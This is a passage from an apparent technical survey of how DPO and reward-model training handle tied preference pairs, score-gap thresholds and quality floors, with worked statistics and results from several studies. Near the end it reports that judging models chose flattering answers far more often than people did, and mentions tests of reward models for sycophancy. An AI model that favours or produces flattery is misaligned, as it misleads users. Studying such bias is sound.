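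How much this matters depends on t, the share of equally good pairs that tie. For small gaps under Rao–Kupper, dropping ties multiplies the gap by 1 + t, and breaking them with a coin flip multiplies it by 1 − t². If half of equal pairs tie, dropping ties gives an error of +50% and coin flips give −25%. If a fifth do, the errors are +20% and −4%, so coin flips are close to harmless. Under Davidson, dropping ties is exact and coin flips multiply small gaps by 1 − t, so neither treatment is better in general.

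These differences become large once DPO divides the log-odds by β. At β = 0.1, a true gap of 1 should make A about 22,000 times more likely relative to B than it was in the reference model. Under Rao–Kupper with θ = 3, dropping ties raises that factor to about 2.4 million, and breaking them by coin flip lowers it to about 2,200.

Dropping ties inflates small reward gaps by a larger factor than large ones, so no single β can cancel the effect. If every gap grew by a factor of 1.5, multiplying β by 1.5 would be enough. The inflated gaps also aren't additive. For three answers with rewards 2, 1 and 0, dropping ties gives each neighbouring pair log-odds of 1.47, which sum to 2.94, but the outer pair has log-odds of 2.80. No set of Bradley–Terry rewards fits all three pairs, so the fit again depends on how often each comparison occurs.

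Real judges may not use the same threshold for every comparison. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) found that a single tie parameter, in either model, could not describe the ties across all pairs of chatbots, so it gave each pair its own parameter, built from contributions by its two members. Davidson's result still holds with this change, because ν cancels within each pair. Under Rao–Kupper, the inflation would vary with the kind of comparison and would be worst where judges find answers hardest to tell apart.

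### When annotators have to choose

Many human-labelled datasets contain no ties because, as Chen and colleagues note, the instructions typically rule them out. Annotators must name a winner even when they see no difference. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what this does to a Bradley–Terry fit. They assumed Rao–Kupper judges who choose at random wherever they would have reported a tie, so that half of the tie probability goes to each answer. The fitted gap is then

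Δ + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−Δ)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−Δ))]

The second term always has the opposite sign to Δ, so it pulls every gap towards zero. The pull never exceeds log[(1 + θ²)/(2θ)], which is 0.51 for θ = 3 and 0.96 for θ = 5. The 0.77 in the worked case comes from this formula.

Liu, Ge and Zhu argue that a bounded error can still be serious. They cite ten reward models that other researchers trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences. For 83.6% of the pairs, the average estimated gap was between −0.6 and 2.94, and the error can be a considerable fraction of a gap in that range.

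The theorem depends heavily on annotators choosing at random. If annotators under pressure could report which answer they faintly preferred, the labels would follow Bradley–Terry exactly and the gap would be 1. If they followed a habit such as picking the longer answer, the labels would favour length. The formula describes neither case.

Liu, Ge and Zhu propose a correction for datasets without ties. At each training step, they take the model's current gap, solve the formula backwards for the true gap that would produce it, and subtract the error term from the current gap before computing the loss. Taken literally, this makes the problem worse, because the error term is negative when the gap is positive. Subtracting it enlarges the gap inside the loss, so training settles on a smaller gap. In the worked case, the gap would settle at 0.58 instead of 0.77, while adding the term would recover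 the true value of 1. They compare their method to DPO with an offset, which requires a wider gap to reach the same loss, as adding the term would, so their code may differ from the description.

In their experiments, a 160-million-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF ranked 53.3% of test pairs correctly with plain DPO and 60.4% with the correction at θ = 5. Attenuation is unlikely to explain this gain, because shrinking the gap between two answers doesn't change which one ranks higher. A 2.8-billion-parameter model with the correction beat its plain DPO counterpart in 55.8% of comparisons according to one judging model and 53.7% according to another. Both rates exclude ties, which exaggerates the difference between the models if Rao–Kupper is right.

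To get training data with ties, Liu, Ge and Zhu had two open language models, Llama 3 and Qwen2, judge which pairs in HH-RLHF were equally good. Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama marked 847 as ties (about 0.5%) and Qwen marked 3,553 (about 2%). People voting on chatbot answers report ties far more often. Because so few ties would barely affect training, the researchers built smaller datasets with a higher share of ties. A Rao–Kupper version of DPO improved relative to plain DPO as that share rose, though less clearly with Qwen's labels. They name the lack of human tie labels as the work's main limitation.

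### Where people report ties

Chatbot Arena voters declare ties more often when two models are closely matched. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) examined pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all these pairs and 21.1% across close pairs, where the better model won at most 60% of the decisive votes. The correlation between tie rate and winning margin was −0.575. In Lee's main analysis, only 34 model pairs had enough votes and six of those were close, so the 21.1% probably comes from only a few pairs.

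Lee then measured how the treatment of ties changes the apparent differences between models. The margin here is the winner's share of the votes minus one half. With ties dropped, the 10th percentile of the margins was 0.133. Counting each tie as half a vote for both sides lowered it to 0.105, and counting every tie against one fixed side lowered it to 0.093. (The main analysis gives 0.082 for the same percentile with ties dropped, so the samples evidently differ.)

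Half-votes are a common convention, according to *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026), which fits Davidson's model instead. They give the average result of flipping a coin for each tie. If a share t of votes are ties, the margin with half-votes is exactly 1 − t times the margin with ties dropped. Dropping ties therefore makes differences look larger than half-votes do under any model of judges. The fall from 0.133 to 0.105 is a factor of 0.79, which corresponds to a tie rate of about 21%.

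This arithmetic can't settle which figure is closer to the truth, because ties that cluster in close comparisons fit both the Rao–Kupper model, where the larger figure is inflated, and the Davidson model, where it is correct. Comparisons among three answers could help to separate the models. Under Davidson, the decisive log-odds between the best and worst answers equal the sum of the log-odds for the two adjacent pairs, while under Rao–Kupper they are smaller than that sum. The difference was only 0.14 in the earlier example, so the test would need a great many votes on the same answers. Preference datasets can't provide them because they usually hold one label per pair.

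### What a tie teaches

A tied pair trains the model to keep the reference model's ratio between the two answers. Dropping ties removes that signal, in addition to any effect it has on the remaining log-odds.

Ordinary DPO can train a model to bring the implicit reward gap on a tied pair towards zero if the labels are balanced. Suppose training on other pairs has raised the gap to 2. A label that agrees with the gap increases it with weight 0.12, and a label that disagrees reduces it with weight 0.88. When both labels are equally common, the average is a pull of 0.38 towards zero, which vanishes once the gap is zero.

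A tie that appears only once, with one answer marked as chosen, lacks this balance. The two equally rated answers about Ninette de Valois are an example. Guo and colleagues' tie-aware loss, which uses the Rao–Kupper probabilities, makes no update when the implicit gap is zero and pulls any later gap back toward zero. At a gap of 2, the strength of this pull is 0.67 with θ = 3, compared with 0.23 for Davidson's version with ν = 1. DPO with balanced labels falls between the two.

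Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 20,000 pairs, of which 0% to 30% were ties. They report that models trained with their loss predicted preferences better than models trained with DPO, even when the data had no ties. Some of the benefit must therefore come from how the loss handles clear pairs, where it requires a gap larger than α and updates the model more strongly than DPO does.

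Tied answers still differ in some way, and balanced labels teach the model that this difference doesn't affect quality. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a forum post that summarises a paper, develops this idea. A clear preference requires only that one answer score higher, which many combinations of features can satisfy. A tie requires equal scores, so it more tightly constrains the features that vary between the two answers. The dataset's single label for the de Valois pair teaches the model that stating a confidence of 95% helps, whereas balanced labels would teach it that this neither helps nor hurts.

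*Selective Tie Learning* (2026), crediting Moya and colleagues for the analysis, gives two reasons why DPO without ties gives weight to an irrelevant feature. Winners may have more of the feature on average, or the feature may vary together with something that does matter. Adding more pairs of the same kind fixes neither problem. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) explains that ties with balanced labels penalize reliance on the feature without adding any average difference between winners and losers.

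An experiment in the forum post tested this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about one billion parameters. The model had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. In the training data, irrelevant details such as street number and lobby size correlated almost perfectly with quality.

| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
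|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% ties that differ strongly in them | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The percentages are shares of correct recommendations. Both sets with ties were larger than the set of clear pairs, but they were the same size as each other, so extra data cannot explain the difference between 77% and 87%. A correlation of 0.99 is far stronger than most in real preference data, and nobody has shown an effect of this size for chat answers. According to the post, near-ties work almost as well as exact ties. But a scorer that breaks near-ties by style produces unbalanced labels, and training on those labels can increase the model's reliance on style.

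### Adding tied pairs to DPO

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when tied pairs stay in the data. For Chinese–English translation, they used BLOOMZ-mt-7b, a 7-billion-parameter model, and scored its samples with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. For each sentence, they made a clear pair from the best and worst translations and a tied pair from the two different translations with the closest scores. In tied pairs, they counted the higher-scoring translation as the winner. This produced about 16,000 pairs of each kind, and the same method produced about 800 of each for French–English. For summarisation, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on human-judged summaries and took the ties from an earlier DPO run, as described above.

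They measured drift with the KL divergence, the average log-ratio of the trained model's probabilities to the reference model's on the trained model's own outputs. The table compares runs at the same β. The translation model began with a BLEURT score of 61.6, and the summarisation model with a 37.5% win rate against human-written summaries, judged by a reward model.

| Training | Translation score, β = 0.5 | Drift | Summary win rate, β = 0.3 | Drift |
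|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 66.5 | 51.0 | 63.7% | 10.0 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 66.4 | 15.5 | 58.6% | 4.5 |
| Rao–Kupper loss, both | 67.1 | 11.7 | 68.0% | 12.5 |
| Davidson loss, both | 67.1 | 20.2 | 68.8% | 22.5 |

Adding ties to ordinary DPO cut the drift by more than half in both tasks, but it also lowered performance somewhat. Leaving aside one run whose translations tripled in length, the best Chinese–English score fell from 67.1 to 66.6, and the best summarisation win rate fell from 71.5% to 69.5%. The translation drop is small compared with the gain of about five points from training at all. These results support the usual practice of dropping ties, at least for a developer who uses ordinary DPO and cares only about the benchmark.

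The labels on the ties seem to have mattered little. When Chen and colleagues reversed the winner in every tied summary pair, the win rate of plain DPO rose from 58.6% to 60.9%. With 256 test summaries, chance alone can move the rate by about 3 points.

Held-out translation pairs show more directly how ties restrain the model. At β = 0.1, the model trained only on clear pairs gave tied pairs an average implicit gap of 0.7, with a standard deviation of 13.2. The gaps had no consistent direction, but most were large enough to imply a near-certain preference. A gap of 13 at this β means training changed the log-ratio between two almost equally good translations by 130. With ties in the data, the standard deviation fell to 4.8 under ordinary DPO, 2.0 under the Davidson loss and 1.3 under the Rao–Kupper loss. So when a filter deletes ties, training on the clear pairs still moves the ratio between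 similar answers by large amounts in unpredictable directions.

The tie-aware losses recovered most of the lost performance, but the evidence that they beat DPO trained only on clear pairs is uneven. The evidence is strongest for summarisation, where the Davidson loss reached 67.2% at a drift of about 10, against 63.7% for DPO on clear pairs. However, that gap is close to what chance could produce, and each result comes from a single random seed. For Chinese–English, every run on clear pairs ended with a drift of at least 29, so it is unclear whether DPO with a larger β would have matched the tie-aware losses at a drift of 12.

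The French–English results suggest the opposite. Training on clear pairs with β = 1.5 gave a BLEURT score of 76.5 at a drift of 10.7. Training with the Rao–Kupper loss gave the same score at nearly the same drift, but the translations were 20% to 28% too long. They scored about 30 instead of 39 on BLEU, an older measure that counts word sequences shared with a human translation. Plain DPO with ties kept a BLEU of 39 at a drift of 8.5. BLEURT was used to select the pairs, define the ties and score the results, so the other measures deserve at least as much weight.

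Later experiments by Chen and colleagues used definitions of a tie that depend less on one scorer. In translation, they treated a pair as tied when quality measures disagreed on its ranking. Training on these ties with tie-aware losses beat training on clear pairs alone on all the measures. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When all eight sampled solutions to a problem were correct, they paired two at random as a tie. A rule that pairs correct solutions with incorrect ones would drop these problems. The tie-aware losses again did better, mainly because the model kept more of its existing correct answers.

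## Keeping only pairs with a large score gap

A minimum score gap removes ties and pairs whose scores differ only slightly. Developers defend the rule because close pairs have more wrong labels and because DPO treats every label as certain, which is nearly correct only when one response is clearly better. In most experiments, training on pairs with wide gaps produces better chat models than training on close pairs. The evidence that it beats training on the full dataset is weaker. A high threshold also strengthens any traits besides quality that the scorer rewards.

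### Fewer reversed labels

Under the Bradley–Terry model, 38% of labels favour the worse response when the true gap is 0.5, 27% when it is 1, 12% when it is 2 and 5% when it is 3. Keeping only pairs with a large score gap therefore lowers the share of reversed labels, as long as score gaps track true gaps.

They seem to, at least roughly. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, trained a reward model on HH-RLHF and sorted 512 of its training pairs by the size of the score gap. GPT-4 then compared the two responses in each pair 12 times. In the fifth of the pairs with the widest gaps, it agreed with 83% of the original labels. In the fifth with the narrowest gaps, it agreed with fewer than half. (The reward model had already seen these labels, so its gaps probably look more informative here than they would on new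 pairs.)

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how reversed labels affect win rate against the starting model. They treated the labels from an 11-billion-parameter reward model as correct, reversed a set share of them, and trained a 770-million-parameter model with DPO. When the share was below 30%, raising it by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The noise rates they collected from earlier work mostly lie between 20% and 40%, so the benefit of cleaning a dataset depends heavily on how noisy it was to begin with.

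How well a threshold removes labeling errors also depends on the kind of noise. Under Bradley–Terry, reversed labels concentrate in pairs with close scores, which a threshold can remove. An annotator who clicks the wrong button one time in ten does so at every gap, so a threshold leaves that error rate unchanged. Gao and colleagues report that confidence-based filtering helps significantly only for certain types of noise.

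They also count every label that contradicts the true ranking as noise, including honest minority votes. When people split 62 to 38, the model learns from the 38% that the preference is mild. A threshold discards this information along with the mistakes.

### Shrinkage, inflation and β

In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) offer a theory of why wide gaps help. They assume that reward is a weighted sum of features, and that a label depends on the true gap plus an outside error, which may come from careless annotators or an inaccurate scorer. The error makes labels less one-sided than the true gap implies. For example, if the error has a standard deviation of 2 and the true gap is 1, 65% of labels agree with the true ranking instead of 73%, and a model fitted to them estimates a gap of about 0.63. A true gap of 3 shrinks to about 1.9. As the error grows without limit, the labels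 approach coin flips and the best weights approach zero.

Keeping only pairs with large observed gaps has the opposite effect, because it makes the labels more one-sided and so inflates the learned weights. Errors rarely reverse the order of two responses that are far apart, so fewer labels are wrong. Among the pairs that pass, errors also favour the winner on average, which is the selection on noise that Heckman analysed. Deng and colleagues note that if the features separate winners from losers perfectly, only regularization or early stopping limits this inflation.

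The theory gives the direction of each effect but no threshold at which they cancel. In the example, the error shrinks every gap by about the same proportion, while selection on noise adds more to small gaps than to large ones.

A developer could undo uniform shrinkage without discarding any data. DPO divides the log-odds by β, so lowering β from 0.1 to 0.063 would give the same ideal model as labels without the outside error. When Gao and colleagues instead raised β to try to protect the model from noisy labels, it generally did not help and sometimes lowered the win rate, which fits this reasoning.

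Lin and colleagues justify the rule differently. Suppose a share p of people prefer the chosen response and the reward model gives it a lead of Δ. Training puts all the weight on the chosen response, while a loss averaged over people's judgments would put weight p on it and 1 − p on the other. The two losses differ by (1 − p)·Δ. Squaring this and averaging over the dataset, they arrive at

[Var(p) + (1 − E[p])²] × E[Δ²]

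and conclude that data with high and uniform p are best. But the formula multiplies two averages as if p and Δ were unrelated, and a wider gap raises both. It also compares the losses one pair at a time. Over many similar pairs, human labels favour each side in the right proportions, and the errors average out. They don't average out when a scorer assigns the labels, because then the higher-rated response wins every time.

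### Treating a probable win as a certain one

Direct Nash Optimization, which Rosset and colleagues introduced in 2024, relies on a gap threshold to justify this kind of approximation. The method looks for a model whose answers win at least half of their comparisons against those of any other model. In each round, the reward of a response is its expected win rate against the current model's answers. If one response has a reward g higher than another, the target probability is σ(g), and training fits the implicit gap d to it with the loss

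−σ(g)·log σ(d) − σ(−g)·log σ(−d)

When σ(g) is close to 1, the second term almost vanishes, leaving the DPO loss. The practical version of the method therefore keeps only pairs with a wide gap in ratings and trains on them with DPO.

Tsai and colleagues point out that win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the gap g cannot exceed 1 and the target σ(g) cannot exceed 0.73. Rosset and colleagues raise this limit by multiplying all rewards, and the coefficient that corresponds to β, by the same constant, which leaves the ideal model unchanged. For the target to reach 0.95, the scaled gap has to be at least 2.94. That requires a constant of 3.7 for two responses with win rates of 0.9 and 0.1, but 14.7 for win rates of 0.6 and 0.4. A larger constant weakens the theory's guarantee for a given amount of data, so the threshold helps by removing the close pairs, which keeps the constant small.

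Tsai and colleagues used β = 0.1 throughout and ratings from 0 to 6 instead of win rates. They say that varying β at a fixed threshold would test the scaling argument, but they did not run that experiment.

### Small subsets against whole datasets

Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 pairs at a time from three datasets: human-rated summaries of Reddit posts, HH-RLHF dialogues and UltraFeedback. They used two scorers, an external reward model from the Skywork series and the implicit reward of a small model that they had trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs. A gap is negative when the response that the dataset marks as rejected scores higher than the chosen one. The table gives win rates in percent, with GPT-4 as judge.

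| Training pairs | Summaries | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 at random | 46.50 | 84.25 | 82.86 |
| Widest external gaps | 66.25 | 82.25 | 91.18 |
| External gaps near zero | 42.00 | 76.50 | 73.29 |
| Most negative external gaps | 22.00 | 69.75 | 25.84 |
| Widest implicit gaps | 30.75 | 92.25 | 89.81 |
| Implicit gaps near zero | 43.00 | 81.25 | 77.14 |
| Both scorers combined | 83.25 | 90.25 | 91.68 |
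| All pairs | 36.75 | 92.00 | 80.99 |

On summaries, training on the pairs with the widest external score gaps beat training on the full dataset by almost 30 points. Training on a random subset also beat the full dataset, by about 10 points, so some of the advantage comes from using less data. The random subset is therefore the fairer baseline, and the widest-gap pairs beat it by about 20 points.

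On HH-RLHF, the same rule with the same scorer did two points worse than random selection. With 400 test prompts, that difference could be chance, but there is no sign of a benefit. Filtering by the implicit gap showed the opposite pattern, scoring best on HH-RLHF and far below random on summaries. The choice of scorer therefore matters as much as the decision to filter.

Close pairs did worse than random ones in all six comparisons. Pang and colleagues also found that results declined as gaps narrowed, using 5,000-pair subsets of UltraFeedback. The rows with negative gaps show how much training on labels that strongly contradict the reward model's scores can hurt results. A rule that keeps the widest positive gaps removes those labels as well as the close pairs, so its gain over random selection reflects both gap size and the agreement filter described earlier. Training loss doesn't help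 distinguish good pairs from bad ones here, because it fell as quickly on pairs with the most negative gaps as on those with the most positive.

Deng and colleagues recommend BeeS, a method that combines the scorers. It converts each gap into a number between 0 and 1, treats the results as independent estimates of the probability that the label is right, and combines them with Bayes' rule. Two estimates of 0.9 give 0.99, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.5. The external and implicit gaps correlate only weakly on UltraFeedback, so requiring both to be large removes many pairs that one scorer alone would keep.

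They then selected 6,000 pairs, about 10% of UltraFeedback, for two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. They also used a version of the dataset in which samples from a Llama model replace the original answers. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 questions, a judging model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows length-controlled win rates, which are statistically adjusted for answer length.

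| Training pairs | Base model, original answers | Chat model, original answers | Base model, new answers | Chat model, new answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 at random | 12.33 | 22.74 | 11.58 | 31.51 |
| Widest external gaps | 16.61 | 26.28 | 21.11 | 35.10 |
| Widest implicit gaps | 19.33 | 29.71 | 18.88 | 33.71 |
| BeeS | 19.53 | 30.03 | 21.67 | 36.36 |
| All pairs | 17.32 | 28.64 | 19.92 | 32.31 |

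BeeS beat the full dataset in every column, by 1.4 to 4.1 points. A plain threshold on the external reward model's gap, which is closer to what most recipes use, beat the full dataset only on the new answers. Among other chat models, BeeS improved Mistral-7B by 8 points and Qwen2.5-7B by 6.5, but Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model in the study, by only 0.2 (its unadjusted win rate rose by about 3 points). One larger model is too little evidence to conclude that the benefit shrinks with model size.

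### Raising the threshold

Tsai and colleagues tested five score-gap thresholds, running three rounds of Direct Nash Optimization on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at each. GPT-4o rated the responses, including its own. It also judged the final AlpacaEval comparisons, which compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4o's.

| Threshold | Pairs kept | Mean rating of rejected responses | Length-controlled win rate | Average answer length (characters) |
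|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.6% | 2,978 |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.7% | 2,931 |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 39.0% | 2,619 |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.4% | 2,551 |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.1% | 2,542 |

Training improved on the untrained model's score of 31.7% at every threshold, and the five results lie within 2.4 points of one another. The run with the highest threshold scored slightly higher than the run with the lowest, using far fewer pairs. Most of the pairs that pass a low threshold may be redundant, or the harm from losing data may roughly cancel the benefit of cleaner labels.

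The mean rating of the chosen responses stayed between 5.8 and 6.0, so almost all of the extra gap came from worse rejected responses. At a threshold of 5, the model learns to prefer excellent answers to terrible ones, but its training data contains no pairs of an excellent answer and a decent one.

These results have serious limits. Each threshold was run only once, and the number of training updates changed along with the number of pairs. A run with the same threshold of 2 but a different configuration reached 43.9%, about 6 points higher, so implementation details changed the result more than moving the threshold across its whole range did. The sweep also has no unfiltered run, because even the lowest threshold removes ties. Rosset and colleagues compared filtered with unfiltered training and found that filtering helped. The experiments date from 2024, and the models are old by current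 standards.

### Reward models trained on wide gaps

The rule can also select data for a separate reward model. Lin and colleagues trained an initial reward model on all their HH-RLHF data, ranked the pairs by the absolute value of the gap between that model's scores, and trained new reward models on subsets ranging from the top 40% to the top 90%. Because they ignored the sign of the gap, a pair could stay even if its label contradicted the initial model. Their test therefore isolates gap size more cleanly than the one by Deng and colleagues.

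Filtering barely changed how often the reward models ranked test pairs correctly, but what the researchers call calibrated accuracy rose with the threshold. This is the average of σ(score gap), the accuracy that the model's own scores imply it should have. On random subsets, it fell as the amount of data fell. The researchers count the rise as an improvement. But parameter inflation would also widen the gaps without changing accuracy, and wider gaps are an improvement only if the original ones were too narrow.

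Keeping the narrowest gaps instead produced reward models with less than 50% accuracy, which is worse than guessing.

The language models that learned from the filtered reward models did improve. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred their answers to the chosen responses in the dataset. The last row comes from a test with DPO, which used implicit gaps and no separate reward model.

| Language model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best wide-gap subset |
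|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% (40% kept) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% (60% kept) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% (50% kept) |
| Llama 2 7B with DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% (60% kept) |

Choosing the best of several subsets by test score overstates the gain over the full data. But the random subsets were chosen the same way, and the filtered ones still beat them by 6 to 11 points. Lin and colleagues conclude that keeping 50% to 60% of the data works best. They suspect that stricter filtering leaves pairs that are too uniform, which teaches the reward model a simplified preference.

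### What else the scorer rewards

A large gap means that the scorer strongly favours one response, whether because of its quality or because of a bias. Suppose that 80% of the variance in score gaps comes from differences in quality and 20% from an unwanted bias toward length, and that the two parts are independent and normally distributed. If gaps are measured in standard deviations, then among pairs with a gap of g, the length part averages 0.2g with a standard deviation of 0.4. The chosen response is therefore longer with probability Φ(0.5g) and, by the same reasoning, better with probability Φ(2g).

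| Smallest gap kept | Share of pairs kept | Chosen response is better | Chosen response is longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 100% | 85% | 65% |
| 1 standard deviation | 32% | 99.5% | 77% |
| 2 standard deviations | 4.6% | over 99.9% | 88% |

At a gap of exactly 2, the chosen response is longer in 84% of pairs. The share is higher for wider gaps, so the average in the last row is 88%. With a minimum gap of one standard deviation, nearly all the remaining quality labels are correct. Raising the minimum to two standard deviations adds almost no accuracy, but it makes length a much more reliable predictor of which response was chosen.

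The filter removes counterexamples, pairs in which the shorter response wins, which can teach the model that length is not what matters. These make up 35% of the full data but only 12% of pairs with a score gap above two standard deviations. Among the pairs that remain, every one with a quality lead below 2 has a longer chosen response. Length's share of the average gap does not increase and is 20% in every row.

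Human labels do not prevent this. Suppose people judge quality alone and the scorer only decides which pairs stay. Across all pairs, the response people choose is longer exactly half the time. Among pairs with a score gap above 2, it is longer 88% of the time, because a gap that large usually requires the quality and length differences to favor the same response. Filtering also raises the correlation between these differences from 0 to 0.62. Joseph Berkson described this kind of effect in 1946. Two unrelated diseases can appear related among hospital patients because either one can bring a person to the hospital.

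If a filter selects pairs using only the inputs, the log-odds for each pair of responses stay correct, so a model that could measure quality perfectly might still learn that length is irrelevant. But if a model can detect length more easily than quality, it may come to rely on length, and the filtered data contains few examples that would correct this.

Real scorers do have such preferences. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) took answers to the same question and rewrote them to be longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest of the content as similar as possible. They compared the choices of four reward models and three commercial judging models with the majority vote of three people per pair. Overall, the models' choices differed from the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For the reward models, disagreement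 exceeded 50% on jargon and vagueness but was only about 15% on list formatting, which people also liked. The judging models chose flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

The four reward models and the external scorer that Deng and colleagues used were all trained on the Skywork preference collection. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined a sample of 2,500 pairs from that collection. When only one response in a pair had list formatting, it was the chosen response 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. If a scorer favoured these features to the same degree and the Gaussian example applied, a threshold of two standard deviations would raise the shares to about 89% and 63%. These are projections, since the study did not filter by score gap.

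The filtering experiments have not shown the expected harm so far. In the sweep by Tsai and colleagues, answers became about 15% shorter as they raised the threshold. They suggest this may be partly because GPT-4o's answers, which were typically shorter, won a larger share of the remaining pairs. Deng and colleagues trained a model over three rounds with newly sampled pairs, and its final answers were slightly shorter when they kept a quarter of the pairs than when they kept them all. Lin and colleagues tested their reward models for sycophancy and other unwanted tendencies. Models trained on filtered pairs generally showed less of them than models trained on random subsets, though the results fluctuated a lot.

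None of these studies measured the scorer's biases before filtering, so their results don't rule out that filtering amplified some other bias. A developer could easily check for this by comparing how often the chosen response is longer, more flattering or more heavily formatted than the rejected one before and after applying the threshold.

### Instructions, facts and truthfulness

Most of this evidence rests on chat answers that another model judged. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied prompts that set several constraints, such as a word limit or a required ending. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on three sets of 5,000 pairs, in which the responses differed on one constraint, two, or three or more. On SysBench, the model satisfied 80.9%, 82.9% and 83.2% of constraints, respectively. On the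 first turn of Multi-IF, whose constraints simple programs can check, average accuracy was 75.1%, 75.5% and 76.5%. Wide gaps helped here too, but only by 1 to 2 points. They attribute the gain to errors by the model that checked the training responses, since a single mistake can reverse a gap of one but rarely a gap of three.

Their work also shows how a total score can hide differences. If one response satisfies constraints A, B and C and another satisfies D, E and F, their scores tie although they differ on all six, and a gap rule would discard the pair. Huang and colleagues keep it by reversing constraints in the prompt. For example, "fewer than 200 words" becomes "at least 200 words", so that one response satisfies all six constraints and the other satisfies none. When they sampled five responses to each of 5,000 prompts without this step, 23% of the prompts yielded no pair with a score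 gap. A gap rule would leave the model nothing to learn from on those prompts, even where the responses broke different constraints.

Keeping only pairs with a large score gap works less well for factual accuracy. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) grouped pairs by the difference in their factuality scores and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with DPO on equal numbers from each group. On test sets unlike the training data, the model trained on the middle group, with differences of roughly 0.1 to 0.2, consistently did better than the one trained on the group with the largest differences. The paper suggests this may be because preference training mainly draws out knowledge the model already has, while the scores measure agreement with outside sources. A response can therefore score much higher than its alternative because of facts the model doesn't know.

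The evidence on truthfulness is limited. Pang and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison of DPO and reinforcement learning by Xu and colleagues as showing that removing difficult pairs can hurt DPO on "truthworthy" tasks. The word may be a misspelling of "trustworthy", which would also cover safety, so the citation only weakly supports a claim about truthful answers.

Their results include scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The filtered method drops pairs by their loss under a trained model, not by their score gap. It scored 53.9 with Llama-3-8B, compared with 53.5 for ordinary DPO, but 46.0 with Mistral-7B, compared with 53.1. The Mistral result is a reason for concern about filtering out difficult pairs, but a direct test would need to vary the score-gap threshold and measure truthfulness while holding the number of pairs constant.

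## Quality floors and best-versus-worst pairing

A minimum score gap doesn't account for how good the two responses are. With a threshold of 2 points, a pair rated 3 and 1 passes just as a pair rated 9 and 7 does. Quality floors and best-versus-worst pairing instead select responses by their position on the scale. Developers set floors because they doubt that a model can learn much from two bad answers, though models have improved by training on pairs in which both answers were worse than what the model itself could write. Best-versus-worst pairing works well with about five samples per prompt and less well with hundreds.

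### A floor on the chosen response or on the better one

When the same scorer rates the responses and labels the pair, the chosen response is always the higher-rated one, so a floor on the chosen response removes the same pairs as a floor on the higher-rated response.

The two rules differ when people supply the labels. Suppose a reward model rates response A at 9 and response B at 5, and the floor is 6. A floor on the higher-scoring response keeps the pair whichever response people preferred, but a floor on the chosen response keeps it only if they preferred A. Every remaining label on this comparison then favours A, as with the strictest agreement filter. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a method that discards pairs with a poor chosen response during training. One of its datasets, HH-RLHF, is labelled by people, so whether a pair is kept can depend on which response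 they preferred.

*DharmaOCR* sets a quality floor for the better response and a minimum gap between the two responses that depends on the better one's quality. A judging model rates each transcription from 0 to 1,000 for completeness, precision, formatting and structure, and the four ratings are averaged.

| Score of the better transcription | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| Below 800 | Discard the pair |
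| 800 to 899 | A gap of at least 400 |
| 900 or more | A gap of at least 200 |

The developers argue that two poor transcriptions give the model no reliable target. The pairing requirement loosens abruptly at a rating of 900. A transcription rated 899 needs a partner rated 499 or lower, while one rated 900 can be paired with anything rated up to 700, so a one-point error by the judge can decide whether the filter keeps a pair.

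Each of 23,726 pages had five candidate transcriptions, which form ten pairs. The rule and some further quality checks kept 49,170 of the 237,260 pairs, or about two per page. One of the five candidates was the reference transcription, which should usually score well, so the floor probably removed few pages entirely. It could remove more for a developer who samples only from the model in training and so has no reference among the candidates.

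The main purpose of this training was to stop models from repeating the same words endlessly. The developers kept looping outputs as rejected responses where they could, but if one transcription loops and the other is merely full of errors, both may score below 800. The floor then discards a pair that would have taught the model which failure is worse. DPO still reduced looping in all five models, for example from 1.61% to 0.20% of pages in one and from 16.13% to 4.03% in another. Without a run on unfiltered pairs, it is unclear whether the floor helped.

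### Five answers to three prompts

The table applies both kinds of rule to invented scores for five sampled answers per prompt.

| Prompt | Scores | Best against worst | DharmaOCR rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 950, 950, 950, 950, 950 | No pair | No pair |
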